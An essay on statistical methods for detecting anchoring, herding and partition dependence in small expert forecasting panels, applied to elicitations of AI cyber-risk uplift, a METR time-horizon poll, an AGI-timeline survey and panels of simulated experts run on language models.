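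The experiment also suggests that asking for a whole distribution can reduce anchoring. The two anchors separated the averages by 189 dollars when people gave a single estimate, but by only 80 dollars when they drew a histogram. Drawing one seems to make people consider values that a single estimate lets them ignore. A panel can do this with little extra effort for a quantity such as a date or a cost. The probability of one event has no equivalent histogram of outcomes, and the lowest and highest plausible values in the IDEA format are a much weaker substitute. Narrower ranges from members who have seen the number than from those who haven't may still be a clue to anchoring, but a difference of 7 to 11 per cent would be far too small to detect with ten people.

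## Testing by asking the question again

Asking panel members some questions twice provides a benchmark for the spread of the panel's estimates. The gap between one person's two answers shows how much an estimate varies when nothing has changed. If ten experts agree with one another more closely than they agree with their own earlier answers, their judgements are probably not independent. The analyst can also change the date in the question, which should change the answers, or put the question in a logically equivalent form, which should not change them.

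### The identical question after a delay

Within-person noise is the variation in one person's answers to the same question on different occasions when no new evidence has arrived. Suppose a member says 20 per cent in the first session and 30 per cent three weeks later. The difference is 0.54 in log-odds. Both answers contain noise, so differences vary √2 times as much as single answers do, and the analyst has to divide by √2 to get the noise in one answer. For *N* pairs of answers with differences *d*, the estimate is

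noise = √(Σ*d*² / 2*N*).

For this one pair it is 0.38, but one pair is far too few. Ten members who repeat the five companion questions provide 50 pairs. If most members moved the same way on a question, they probably all saw some news, so the analyst should first subtract that question's average shift from each difference. This uses up one pair's worth of information per question, so the formula should use 45 pairs instead of 50. An estimate of 0.40 would then have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.50.

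Noise of about 0.40 in log-odds is plausible for professionals. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in written cases based on real patients. Five cases appeared twice among several dozen. The two estimates differed by no more than 10 percentage points 62 per cent of the time, by 11 to 20 points 25 per cent of the time, and by more than that 13 per cent of the time. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the noise in a single answer was about 9 points, which is 0.35 to 0.45 in log-odds for probabilities between 30 and 70 per cent.

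The main difficulty is that members may remember their first answer and anchor the second on it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. If a member gives the remembered answer a weight of *c*, the difference between the answers shrinks to (1 − *c*) times the size it would have without anchoring. With *c* = 0.5, true noise of 0.40 would appear as 0.20.

Experiments designed for another purpose provide some evidence that this influence fades. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) asked students eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess for each. They were testing whether the average of two guesses is more accurate than either alone, and it was. The distance between the guesses can be calculated from the published errors, because the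 squared difference between any two guesses equals twice the sum of their squared errors minus four times the squared error of their average. The typical difference was 15.6 percentage points among the 471 students who guessed again immediately and 18.5 among the 140 who did so three weeks later. The same calculation for the original experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler gives 18.8 and 22.7 points.

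In both experiments, the guesses were about a fifth further apart after three weeks, as expected if people gradually forget their first answer. The differences between guesses are too large to use as estimates of noise, because the instructions required people to change their guess. Steegen and colleagues also recruited the two groups of students separately, so some of the increase may come from differences between the groups.

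Filler questions on similar topics also help. People often remember an answer from twenty minutes earlier, particularly an extreme one, but they are less likely to repeat it after answering other questions. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (2020) reports an experiment with a memory-interference task between the repeats, and notes that there was little evidence on the size of memory effects within a single survey. The analyst can easily check for memory effects by asking members, after they give their second answers, to write down their first. If those who remember correctly show much less noise than those who don't, memory is probably keeping the answers consistent.

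A longer delay before asking again makes experts less likely to remember their first answers, but it also leaves more time for new evidence to change their estimates. Memory makes the noise look too small, while new evidence makes it look too large. Three weeks is a compromise for a fast-moving subject, and several months would be better where little changes.

### A different date or threshold

An expert who gives the same probability for one year and for three years may have ignored the date. Suppose a panel's median probability of an event within one year is 30 per cent. If the chance stays at 30 per cent each year until the event happens, the probability that it hasn't happened after three years is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so the three-year answer should be about 66 per cent.

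If the panel says 35 per cent instead, it leaves only 5 points for the second and third years. The event has a 70 per cent chance of not happening in the first year, so these 5 points imply that, if it doesn't, it has a chance of 0.05/0.70, or about 7 per cent, of happening in the next two years. The yearly chance would have to fall from 30 per cent to less than 4.

It might fall that far. For example, a treaty may be up for a vote this spring and be abandoned if it fails. Uncertainty about the yearly chance also lowers the three-year figure. An expert who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 55 or 5 per cent should say 30 per cent for one year but only 53 per cent for three, because a year without the event is evidence for the lower rate. So an answer below 66 per cent is worth asking the expert about, but it is not in itself an error.

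The quickest way to find out what the members believe is to ask them, "If the event has not happened after one year, how likely is it in the following two?" Members who expect the risk to fall sharply after the first year will answer about 7 per cent and can usually give a reason. If they say 40 per cent, their answers imply a probability of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 58 per cent, within three years, and their three-year estimate of 35 per cent was probably a small adjustment from the 30 per cent they had just given for one year.

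Changing the order tests this more directly. The analyst randomly chooses half the members to answer the one-year question first and the other half to answer the three-year question first. The opening answers have no earlier answer to follow. If the medians of the opening answers are 30 and 60 per cent, but members who started at 30 go on to say 35 for three years, they are holding to their first number. If the opening answers are both close to 30, people are ignoring the date, or applying some outside figure to whatever date they see. (Five people in each half can reveal only a large difference, so it helps to do the same with several companion questions.)

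People can ignore dates even when they have no earlier answer to anchor on. In early 2012, randomly selected groups of forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave 40 per cent for the next three months, and a separate group gave 41 per cent for the next six. Superforecasters, the top 2 per cent in a series of forecasting tournaments, gave 15 and 24 per cent. At a constant rate, 15 per cent over three months implies 28 per cent over six, so the superforecasters were fairly close. The ordinary forecasters did unusually badly on this question. On others they adjusted for the date, but too little. They may have judged which side looked stronger and reported that as a probability.

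Changing the threshold can separate anchoring from ordinary reasoning even more clearly, because the two can predict opposite movements. The earlier question asked about a disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of the population. If the analyst lowers the threshold to 5 per cent, more disasters qualify, so probabilities should rise or stay the same. But a member who anchors on the number in the question now has a lower anchor, which pulls the estimate down. If a randomly chosen group that sees 5 per cent gives clearly lower probabilities than a group that sees 10, the result is hard to explain except by anchoring on the threshold. A rise is less informative, because it may hide a weaker downward pull from anchoring.

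### The same question in another form

The simplest way to ask an equivalent question is to ask for the complement. Members who gave the probability that the event will happen now give the probability that it won't, and the two should add up to 100 per cent. This can show when people carry over a number without thinking about what it means. If members first put the chance of the event happening at 20 per cent, and another group of similar experts puts the chance of it not happening at 65 per cent instead of 80, a low number on the page may have pulled down both answers.

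Asking for the complement cannot detect other anchors. An expert who knows the published figure of 10 per cent will answer 90 per cent when the question is reversed, and the two answers will still add up to 100 per cent. The answers of an expert who leans towards 50:50 will also add up, because 50 per cent is its own complement.

Asking for a year changes more. Instead of the probability that something happens within ten years, members give the year by which it has an even chance of having happened. The published 10 per cent no longer fits the question, although a published date might replace it, and surveys of AI researchers have obtained noticeably different forecasts from the two forms. To compare the answers, the analyst needs an assumption about how the probability builds up over time. At a constant yearly chance, an expert whose even-odds date is *M* years away should give a probability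 of

1 − 0.5^(10/*M*)

for the next ten years. Suppose a panel's probabilities are all between 25 and 40 per cent, but its even-odds dates range from 8 to 60 years away. Those dates imply probabilities from 58 down to 11 per cent. The close agreement has disappeared, which suggests that it depended on the form of the question. The constant rate may be wrong, so it is better to ask each member for the years at which the probability reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and read the ten-year figure from a curve through those points. Some widening is normal with dates, and the companion questions show how much.

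Asking an expert to repeat a numerical estimate in words is a poor test, because a single phrase can cover a wide range of probabilities. In two surveys by Mellers and colleagues, participants read intelligence-style statements containing phrases such as "likely" and gave the lowest, highest and best numerical interpretation of each phrase. The gap between the lowest and highest interpretations of "likely" was about 34 percentage points even among superforecasters, and 42 to 46 among undergraduates. If an expert says "30 per cent" in one session and "possible" in the next, the analyst can't tell whether they have changed their mind.

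### Drifting towards equal shares

Another way to rephrase a question is to divide the possible outcomes differently. The division should not affect the answers, but probabilities drift towards equal shares among the categories that the question lists or suggests, such as 25 per cent each for four. This bias is called partition dependence. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports it and suggests that people begin with equal probabilities for all the listed events and then adjust too little, much as in Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring, although here the question does not state the anchor.

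The wording of a question can by itself suggest the categories. Ding and Feldman give an example in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two answers, yes and no, and so a probability of 50 per cent. Asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday brings seven days to mind, and so a probability of one in seven. In the 2003 study that they repeated, 49 per cent of people who received questions worded the second way answered with exactly an equal share, compared with 19 per cent of those who received the first wording. The effect remained when people had some relevant knowledge. After participants read part of a recommendation letter, their median estimate of a job candidate's chance of success was 40 per cent with the yes-or-no wording and 23 per cent with the other.

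Ding and Feldman's replication, with 603 Americans, found partition dependence again in most scenarios, but the effect was weaker than in the original study. It did not consistently find the effect in one estimation question or in a task where people chose between bets. The bias seems real, but an analyst shouldn't assume it is as strong in a particular panel as it was in the original study.

Two versions of a question are enough for a rough estimate of the pull. A simple model, close to the one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, mixes a person's underlying belief *p* with an equal share. If the weight on the equal share is λ and the question has *n* categories, the stated probability is

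(1 − λ)*p* + λ/*n*.

This model uses probabilities rather than log-odds. Suppose members say 29 per cent when the options are "by 2030" and "not by 2030", and 21.5 per cent when they are "by 2030", "2031 to 2040", "2041 to 2060" and "later or never". The belief is the same in both versions, so subtracting the second answer from the first cancels it and leaves λ(1/2 − 1/4) = 0.075. The weight λ is therefore 0.30, and the underlying belief is (0.29 − 0.15)/0.70, or 20 per cent.

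With two groups of five members and a spread of 0.6 in log-odds, a difference of this size is about as large as its standard error. To detect it, the analyst would have to average over many questions or ask the same members both versions. Asking the same members is far more efficient, but they may remember the earlier version or work out the new answer from it.

### Earlier answers as further anchors

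*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) deals with this problem by including earlier answers in the model. A project report on the grants website Grantome describes two ways an earlier answer can carry over. People may give a number similar to their last answer, whatever that answer was about. They may also combine their earlier answers by the laws of probability and report the result, even if those answers were biased.

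Each stated probability in the model is a weighted average of four things, plus a random error. In symbols,

stated = (1 − λ − α − β)*p* + λ/*n* + α*r* + β*l* + error,

where *p* is the underlying belief, 1/*n* the equal share, *r* the last answer and *l* the value that earlier answers logically imply.

Imagine an expert who believes that an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2030, another 10 per cent from 2031 to 2035, and so 20 per cent by 2035. Each question is a yes-or-no one and pulls towards 50, so the expert says 18 per cent for the first period and 19 for the second. The next question asks about the whole period to 2035. With the weights below, which are invented for illustration, the answer comes out like this:

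| What goes into the answer | Value (%) | Weight | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the whole period | 20 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Equal split between yes and no | 50 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Last answer (2031 to 2035) | 19 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Sum of the two earlier answers | 37 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Stated probability | | | 29.3 |

The expert believes the probability is 20 per cent but says 29. The earlier answers add to the error because the pull towards 50 had already inflated them.

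An analyst sees only the stated answers and has to infer the underlying beliefs and the weights from them. Asking several questions with different categories, in different orders, makes this possible because the equal share and the earlier answers change while the beliefs stay fixed. Weighted least squares finds the beliefs and weights that come closest to reproducing all the answers, giving more influence to answers with less expected error. For four time periods, the analyst must estimate three weights and three beliefs, since the fourth belief follows from the probabilities adding up to 100 per cent. One expert would therefore have to answer at least seven questions to leave any data for checking the fit.

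The project tested the method on probability judgements from students and from a broader web survey, and found both biases for most questions and people. Prava and colleagues report that the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. Better ordering and formats reduced the biases but did not remove them. These results support giving a panel the two versions of the main question on separate pages, with several companion questions in between, because members who see both versions together will mostly calculate one answer from the other.

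The model has no term for a figure from outside the questionnaire. An analyst could add one, but it would be hard to estimate if the figure influenced every answer. The influence is easier to detect when the published figure covers only one period, such as 10 per cent by 2030. The answers about other periods may then imply a different figure for 2030, unless the members have adjusted them to match.

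### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

The evidence is mixed on whether people whose estimates are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, are also more accurate. Mellers and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. But they also cite forecasting studies in which people first completed tests of coherence. In some cases, giving more weight to the coherent people made the combined forecast over 30 per cent more accurate than a simple average.

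Two surveys compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. Superforecasters did at least as well as the others on every task. When asked for the probability that a cookie had come from the first of two jars, 55 per cent of superforecasters answered within one percentage point of the correct value, compared with 28 per cent of each of the other groups. A combined score for coherence, consistency and the ability to distinguish between extreme phrases correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other.

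These results are a reason to take incoherent answers seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about experts who give the same number twice. "Consistency" in the combined score meant giving narrow ranges for the meaning of a phrase, and nobody's score depended on repeating a forecast. The superforecasters had also worked in teams, while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, so part of the difference may come from practice. None of the tasks included a suspected reference value, and a forecaster who is skilled at probability can still start from a number in last year's report.

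### The noise-floor test

Within-person noise puts a lower limit on how closely independent experts should agree. Write each member's answer as *y* = *x* + *e*, where *x* is the member's settled view and *e* is the noise on the day. If the settled views have a variance of τ² across the panel, and the noise has a variance of σ² and is independent from person to person, the variance of the answers is

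τ² + σ².

If all the members hold exactly the same view, τ² is zero, its smallest possible value. Even then, the variance between people's answers is σ², the same as the variance of one person's answers between occasions. Independent answers therefore cannot vary less between people than within a person, except by chance.

The chi-square distribution shows how often chance would produce a spread as small as the panel's. If the noise follows a bell curve and all *n* members hold the same view, the statistic

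(*n* − 1)*s*² / σ²,

where *s* is the panel's spread, follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Real differences of opinion would only make it larger. The test is therefore cautious about calling a spread too small.

The panel of ten whose answers clustered around a published 30 per cent has a spread of 0.213. If its noise on the companion questions is 0.40, the statistic is 9 × 0.213² / 0.40², or about 2.6. With nine degrees of freedom, chance alone gives a value below 3.33 only 5 per cent of the time, and one as low as 2.6 about 2 per cent of the time. The ten experts agree with one another more closely than one expert would typically agree with his or her own answer three weeks later.

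This result depends on several assumptions.

- The noise comes from questions without a reference value. An expert who starts from the published 30 per cent both times will give steadier answers, so noise measured on the main question would be too small, and the test would compare one anchored number with another.
- The companion questions are about as hard as the main one. Everybody gives 50 per cent for a fair coin every time, and nobody needs to have anchored.
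- No new evidence affected some members and not others between the sessions. It would make the noise look too large and could cause a false alarm, whereas memory of the first answers makes the test less likely to find anything.
- Members answered separately, and they round in the same way on the main question as on the others. If everyone's private value happens to be close to 30 per cent, rounding can hide nearly all the noise.
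- The noise estimate is fairly precise. In this example the result would stop being significant if the true noise were below about 0.35. With 45 pairs' worth of information, the analyst can allow for the uncertainty by comparing the two variances with an *F* test. Their ratio is 0.28, still below the 5 per cent cut-off of about 0.36.

The test also assumes that much of the noise is in the private estimate, for instance because different arguments come to mind on different days. An anchor weight of *w* then shrinks the noise along with the differences of opinion. In the anchor-weight model as first written, the noise comes after the anchor has had its effect, so even complete copying would leave a spread of σ and the test could never detect anchoring. If this assumption holds, the repeated answers to the main question should vary less than the answers to the companion questions, which can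 be checked.

Even if all the noise arises this way, the test reliably detects only strong anchoring. Suppose the panel's spread, including noise, would have been 0.60 without the reference value. At *w* = 0.5 the expected spread is 0.30, and a panel of ten has only about a 25 per cent chance of a significant result. Reaching 80 per cent power would require a *w* of about 0.65. A spread above the floor therefore does not show that the estimates are free of anchoring.

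A spread below the floor is much harder to explain by shared evidence than an ordinary narrow spread, because experts with the same evidence and views should still differ by the noise in their answers. But a very good study could both bring the experts' estimates closer together and make each expert's answer steadier.

### Consistency without independence

An expert who starts from the same published figure each time is likely to give the same answer each time. If the expert's repeated answers vary little on the main question but a normal amount on the companion questions, that pattern suggests anchoring more than reliability.

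Changing the form of the question doesn't necessarily reveal anchoring, because a numerate expert can convert the anchor correctly into each form. Suppose a report gives a 10 per cent chance of an event within one year, and an expert accepts the figure without thinking it through. Asked for the probability that the event will not happen in that year, the expert says 90 per cent. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the expert gives 27 per cent for three years and puts the even-odds date between six and seven years away. These answers are consistent with one another, but the expert derived them all from the report's figure.

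## The tests applied to small panels on AI capabilities

Few small panels on AI publish every member's answers from before and after the discussion, the data these tests need most. SaferAI, a research organisation that models risks from AI, published them for a workshop on malicious hacking. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop and lists the estimates in an appendix.

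### The SaferAI workshop

The experts considered one step in an imagined attack, in which a cybercrime group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems tries to create and install malware. SaferAI told them that the group would succeed 25 per cent of the time without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had produced for another study. The experts then read about five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles for testing AI models. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but none harder.

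The workshop followed a compressed form of the IDEA protocol. For each 15-minute task, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and writing down a first estimate, five discussing the task within one of two groups, and two and a half revising their estimates. The table gives the estimates in per cent, with the experts always in the same order and a dash for those who had left. The spread covers everyone who answered.

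| Task (fastest human solution) | Group A, first | Group A, second | Group B, first | Group B, second | Spread, first | Spread, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 min) | 30, 28, 35, 27 | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25, 75, 25.5 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 2 (42 min) | 55, 40, 35, 42 | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 25.1, 30 | 27, 28, 28 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 3 (2 h 3 min) | 40, –, 30, 50 | 40, –, 32, 45 | 30, –, 30 | 30, –, 30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
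| 4 (4 h 4 min) | 55, –, 40, 60 | 60, –, 55, 60 | 35, –, 32 | 33, –, 33 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 5 (5 h 30 min) | 65, –, 70, 75 | 70, –, 70, 75 | 37, –, 38 | 38, –, 38 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

On the first task, the estimates ranged from 25 to 75 per cent before the discussion and from 25.5 to 30 per cent after it. Most of that change comes from one person, who had probably misread the question and went from 75 to 30 per cent. Without that person, the spread still falls, but only from 0.18 to 0.07.

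By the fourth task, the estimates had formed two clusters. Group A finished at 55 to 60 per cent, and both remaining members of Group B finished at 33 per cent. The groups had adopted different arguments. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than competition puzzles, so a model that solves the puzzles may not be much use in an attack.

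The 25 per cent baseline can't explain this gap by itself, because both groups saw it, and a reference value that everyone weights equally moves the groups' estimates closer together. The centres on task 4 are about 58 per cent for Group A and 33 per cent for Group B, or 1.05 apart in log-odds. If everyone had given the baseline a weight of 0.5, the private centres would have been about 85 and 42 per cent, twice as far apart in log-odds, so the baseline may have hidden some of the disagreement. It could have produced the gap only if the groups gave it very different weights. For example, if everyone privately favoured 58 per cent, Group A would have given the baseline no weight and Group B a weight of about 0.73, and something else would have to explain that difference.

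Discussion within the groups could explain it. Ten of the 29 pairs of first and second answers are identical. In 17 of the other 19, the expert moved towards the average of the other group members' first answers. Some of this movement may be noise, since outliers tend to move towards the average anyway. One member of Group B wrote on the last task that, after the discussion, they should think less about whether a puzzle was hard and more about whether it was "representative of a real network environment". That could be herding or a response to a good argument, and the numbers would look the same either way.

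Group membership is a rival explanation. SaferAI did not assign people to groups at random. It put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and gave each group members from the public and private sectors. On the first task, before the groups had discussed any task, all four members of Group A gave higher answers than two of the three members of Group B. On the second, every first answer in Group A was above every first answer in Group B. If the grouping made no difference, one group's answers would all be above the other's in 2 of the 35 ways to divide seven people into four and three, or about 6 per cent of the time.

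The discussions didn't always widen the gap between the groups. In log-odds, it grew from 0.75 to 1.05 on task 4 and slightly on task 5, but shrank a little on tasks 2 and 3. Most likely, the groups differed somewhat from the start, and each then carried its own argument from one task to the next.

A small change to the timetable would have made this easier to check. The experts gave only their first answers to task 1 before any discussion of the tasks. If they had written down private answers to all five tasks at the start and then discussed them one by one, the session would have taken no longer and the groups would not have influenced any of the first answers.

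### Exclusions, early leavers and rising difficulty

Nine experts took part. Two had to leave after the first hour, and seven answered every question. SaferAI then excluded two people because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. The appendix lists five complete sets of answers and two partial ones, so it apparently omits the excluded answers.

Excluding the people who left early makes little difference. Among the five people who answered everything, the spread falls from 0.20 to 0.07 on the first task and from 0.47 to 0.39 on the second.

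The exclusions could matter much more. Removing people who answered a different question is reasonable, but an organiser is most likely to query answers that look strange, so someone who misreads the question and happens to say 28 per cent stays in. This tends to make a panel look more united than it was. For example, if both excluded experts had said 75 per cent in the second round of task 1, including them would raise the spread from 0.08 to 0.91. The organiser can avoid the problem by publishing the excluded answers with the reasons for excluding them, so that readers can calculate the spread both ways.

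Some participants also said they were inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Rising estimates can be reasonable, since a model that can solve harder tasks should help an attacker at least as much as one that can solve only easier ones, provided the order of difficulty is right. The rise alone therefore doesn't show whether the experts judged each task afresh or added a little to their previous answer.

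Group A's answers suggest some fresh judgement. Two of its three remaining members gave lower final estimates for task 3 than for task 2, and one explained that the third puzzle was more tedious than creative. Group B's answers are harder to interpret. Its two remaining members raised their estimates at every task, by between 1.5 and 5 points each time, and matched each other exactly on the last three. They may have seen little extra danger in each harder puzzle, or they may have anchored on their previous answer. Giving each expert the tasks in a different random order would separate these explanations, because an expert who saw the hardest puzzle first would have only the baseline to start from.

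### Why the baseline is a hard case

The 25 per cent baseline clearly influenced the answers, since experts would be unlikely to give figures like 25.1 or 25.5 per cent without starting from it. But they were supposed to start there, because SaferAI had asked how much a model would add to a 25 per cent chance. An answer close to 25 per cent may be right for a model that can solve only the easiest puzzle.

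This makes the usual tests unreliable. Without the 75, the six first answers to task 1 have a spread of 0.18. If we assume the within-person noise of about 0.40 found among doctors, six independent answers would be that close only about 4 per cent of the time, so the panel seems to fail the noise-floor test. But the doctors had to estimate a whole probability, while these experts took most of theirs from the question and estimated only a small addition, so their answers should contain much less noise. The result also depends on excluding the 75 after seeing it.

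Random baselines alone wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose half the experts assume a baseline of 10 per cent and the other half 40 per cent. Their answers should differ, and the analyst needs to know by how much. One way is to ask a second question whose answer doesn't include the baseline: "Of 100 groups that would fail without the model, how many would succeed with it?" If that share is *f* and the baseline is *b*, the chance of success with the model is

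*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*,

assuming that the model never causes a group to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

An expert who thinks that 30 of the 100 failing groups would succeed should therefore say 37 per cent with the low baseline and 58 per cent with the high one. None of this 21-point difference is anchoring. But suppose the two halves of the panel say 20 and 46 per cent, which implies that only about 10 or 11 of the 100 would succeed. If the same people say 30 when asked directly, their main estimates have stayed too close to the baseline. The analyst should ask the two questions in separate sessions, or experts will calculate one answer from the other.

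The formula also clarifies the disagreement in the workshop. Group A's 60 per cent on task 4 means that the model would rescue about 47 of every 100 failing groups, while Group B's 33 per cent means it would rescue about 11. Asking Group B directly about rescued groups might have shown whether it believed the figure of 11 or was reluctant to move far from 25 per cent.

Experts can instead estimate the baseline themselves. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities. Nobody gave the experts the 0.3 per cent figure, so a supplied baseline can't explain any agreement on it. Each expert's own baseline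 may still have anchored their second estimate, but anchoring on personal figures doesn't make the panel look artificially united.

### SaferAI's larger studies

SaferAI later built a fuller procedure, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The procedure breaks an attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Researchers first estimate each of these without AI, then ask experts how AI would change it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of attack. For one of them, ransomware against small businesses, nine experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability.

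The timing is much better for testing than in the earlier workshop, because experts completed the whole first round on their own before any group discussion. They then attended an online workshop and gave second estimates on their own. They also gave lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence in that range. However, the experts received a baseline for every quantity. They also saw all the task descriptions at once, which Murray and colleagues suggest may have encouraged estimates that rise steadily with difficulty.

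They also acknowledge a risk of anchoring at an earlier stage, when one specialist reviewed each finished baseline model. A reviewer who sees completed figures may stay close to them. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then seek a consensus, though they note that this is more expensive. A cheaper check would be to hide a few of SaferAI's figures until the reviewer has estimated them.

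One of the nine experts gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline. SaferAI suspects that this person ignored the baseline, which would be a mistake in a study of how much AI adds. The least anchored estimate may therefore be one of the least useful in this design.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew with task difficulty only for quantities. This doesn't show that they anchored more on probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. A fairer comparison would express probabilities as log-odds and quantities on a log scale.

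SaferAI also tested whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8. A high correlation isn't reliable evidence of good judgement, because an expert who confidently repeats the shared number will score well if the whole group has anchored.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared the human answers in the ransomware study with those of language models. Its measure of disagreement within the human panel fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. Yet the experts mentioned the panel's average or its feedback in only 0.6 per cent of their written reasons, and the supplied baseline in about 15 per cent. An analyst would have seen very little in those reasons to suggest that the estimates were converging.

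### A poll of METR staff

METR, a research organisation, measures an AI model's capabilities by its "50 per cent time horizon", the task length, in working time for a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR staff took part in an informal poll on how long the longest such horizon would be by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68 per cent that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29 per cent that it would pass 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers.

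The two averages imply a median of about 22 hours. The probability falls by 39 points, from 68 per cent at 16 hours to 29 per cent at 32 hours, and reaches 50 per cent after falling 18 points. By linear interpolation, that is 18/39, or 0.46, of a doubling, and 16 × 2^0.46 is about 22.

This is the median of a curve through two averages, so it may not be the view of any member of staff. Ten people answered one question and twelve answered the other. If the ten all answered both, and the other two were far more or far less optimistic than their colleagues, the median for the ten could be anywhere from about 21 to 23 hours. The forecast was also conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure. METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, and respondents gave an average probability of only about 60 per cent that the question would have a clear answer.

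A spread test is impossible because only the averages are public. A panel of twelve averages 68 per cent if everyone says 68, but also if eight people say 95 and four say 14. The panel would look suspiciously united in the first case and deeply divided in the second. An anonymous list of the answers would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

The thresholds could have acted as anchors. Someone who sees 16 and 32 hours may assume that whoever wrote the questions considers that range realistic. The two thresholds also divide the possible outcomes into three parts, and the average answers assign these parts probabilities of 32, 39 and 29 per cent. These are close to equal thirds, as partition dependence would predict, but a well-informed person who expected about 22 hours might also give these probabilities.

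Asking about other thresholds could separate these explanations. If the staff's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, their published answers imply about a 93 per cent chance of passing 8 hours and a 6 per cent chance of passing 64. If a random half of the staff had seen 8 and 64 instead of 16 and 32, answers near 93 and 6 would suggest that they had a real forecast in mind, and answers closer to 67 and 33 that they were spreading probability over whatever categories they saw. Showing each person only one threshold would be better still, because nobody could then infer a range.

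Trend lines are another possible anchor. METR's highest published result at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, and 22 hours is three doublings above that. Three doublings take a year at one every four months, the pace over part of METR's record, and 21 months at the slower pace of one every seven months. The implied median is therefore close to the faster trend extended to the deadline. Trends are evidence, and METR's staff know their own especially well, so close agreement would be unsurprising even without anchoring.

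Respondents may also have seen one another's answers. The poll used Fatebook, an online tool for recording forecasts. Fatebook's stated policy is that only a user's own team can see forecasts made in the messaging service Slack, which still leaves them visible to colleagues. The tool also has a setting that hides other people's forecasts to prevent anchoring. It isn't known whether the poll used Slack or this setting, so herding remains possible. Anyone who runs a similar poll should turn the setting on and report that they did.

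METR was working on several ways to extend its measure, but none was certain to succeed, so it might not be confident enough to report a number by the end of 2026. Even a clear result would be a single event, which couldn't show whether 68 per cent was an honest judgement or an anchored one.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

The makeup of a panel is sometimes a more likely explanation for close agreement than any number its members saw. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. They estimated the date by which artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, is as likely as not to have arrived. The middle half of respondents gave dates between about 2032 and 2037.

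Critics argued that the narrow spread of medians understates how much informed people disagree. One pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of rapid AI progress, whose range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195. But one person's uncertainty doesn't contradict a narrow spread of medians, because fifty-nine people could each have a range of more than a century and still share the same median.

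A better comparison is with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The middle half of their median dates for the full automation of human work ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, or from about 22 to more than 97 years away. The safety leaders' range runs from about 6 to 11 years away. Forecasts of distant dates naturally vary more, but the leaders were closer together even after allowing for their earlier dates. The far end of their range was less than twice as far away as the near end, compared with more than four times for the researchers.

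Selection could explain the difference between the surveys' forecasts. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on its dangers, and so are more likely to be invited to such a summit. The results were filtered again by including only respondents who consented to appear in them. But the surveys were also more than two years apart and asked about different events, and full automation is a more demanding milestone than most definitions of AGI. The leaders also tend to read the same forecasts, so a shared reference value may have influenced their estimates.

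To reveal selection, the organisers would have to ask the same questions, at the same time, of people who know the evidence but do not belong to this community. As an easier first check, they could report the overall spread with and without the respondents who kept their answers private.

### Panels of language models

An analyst can repeat an elicitation on a language model with one input changed, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt. Lorenz and Fritz built panels of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on the same model. The simulated experts gave estimates and reasons, read a summary of the panel's views, and revised their answers.

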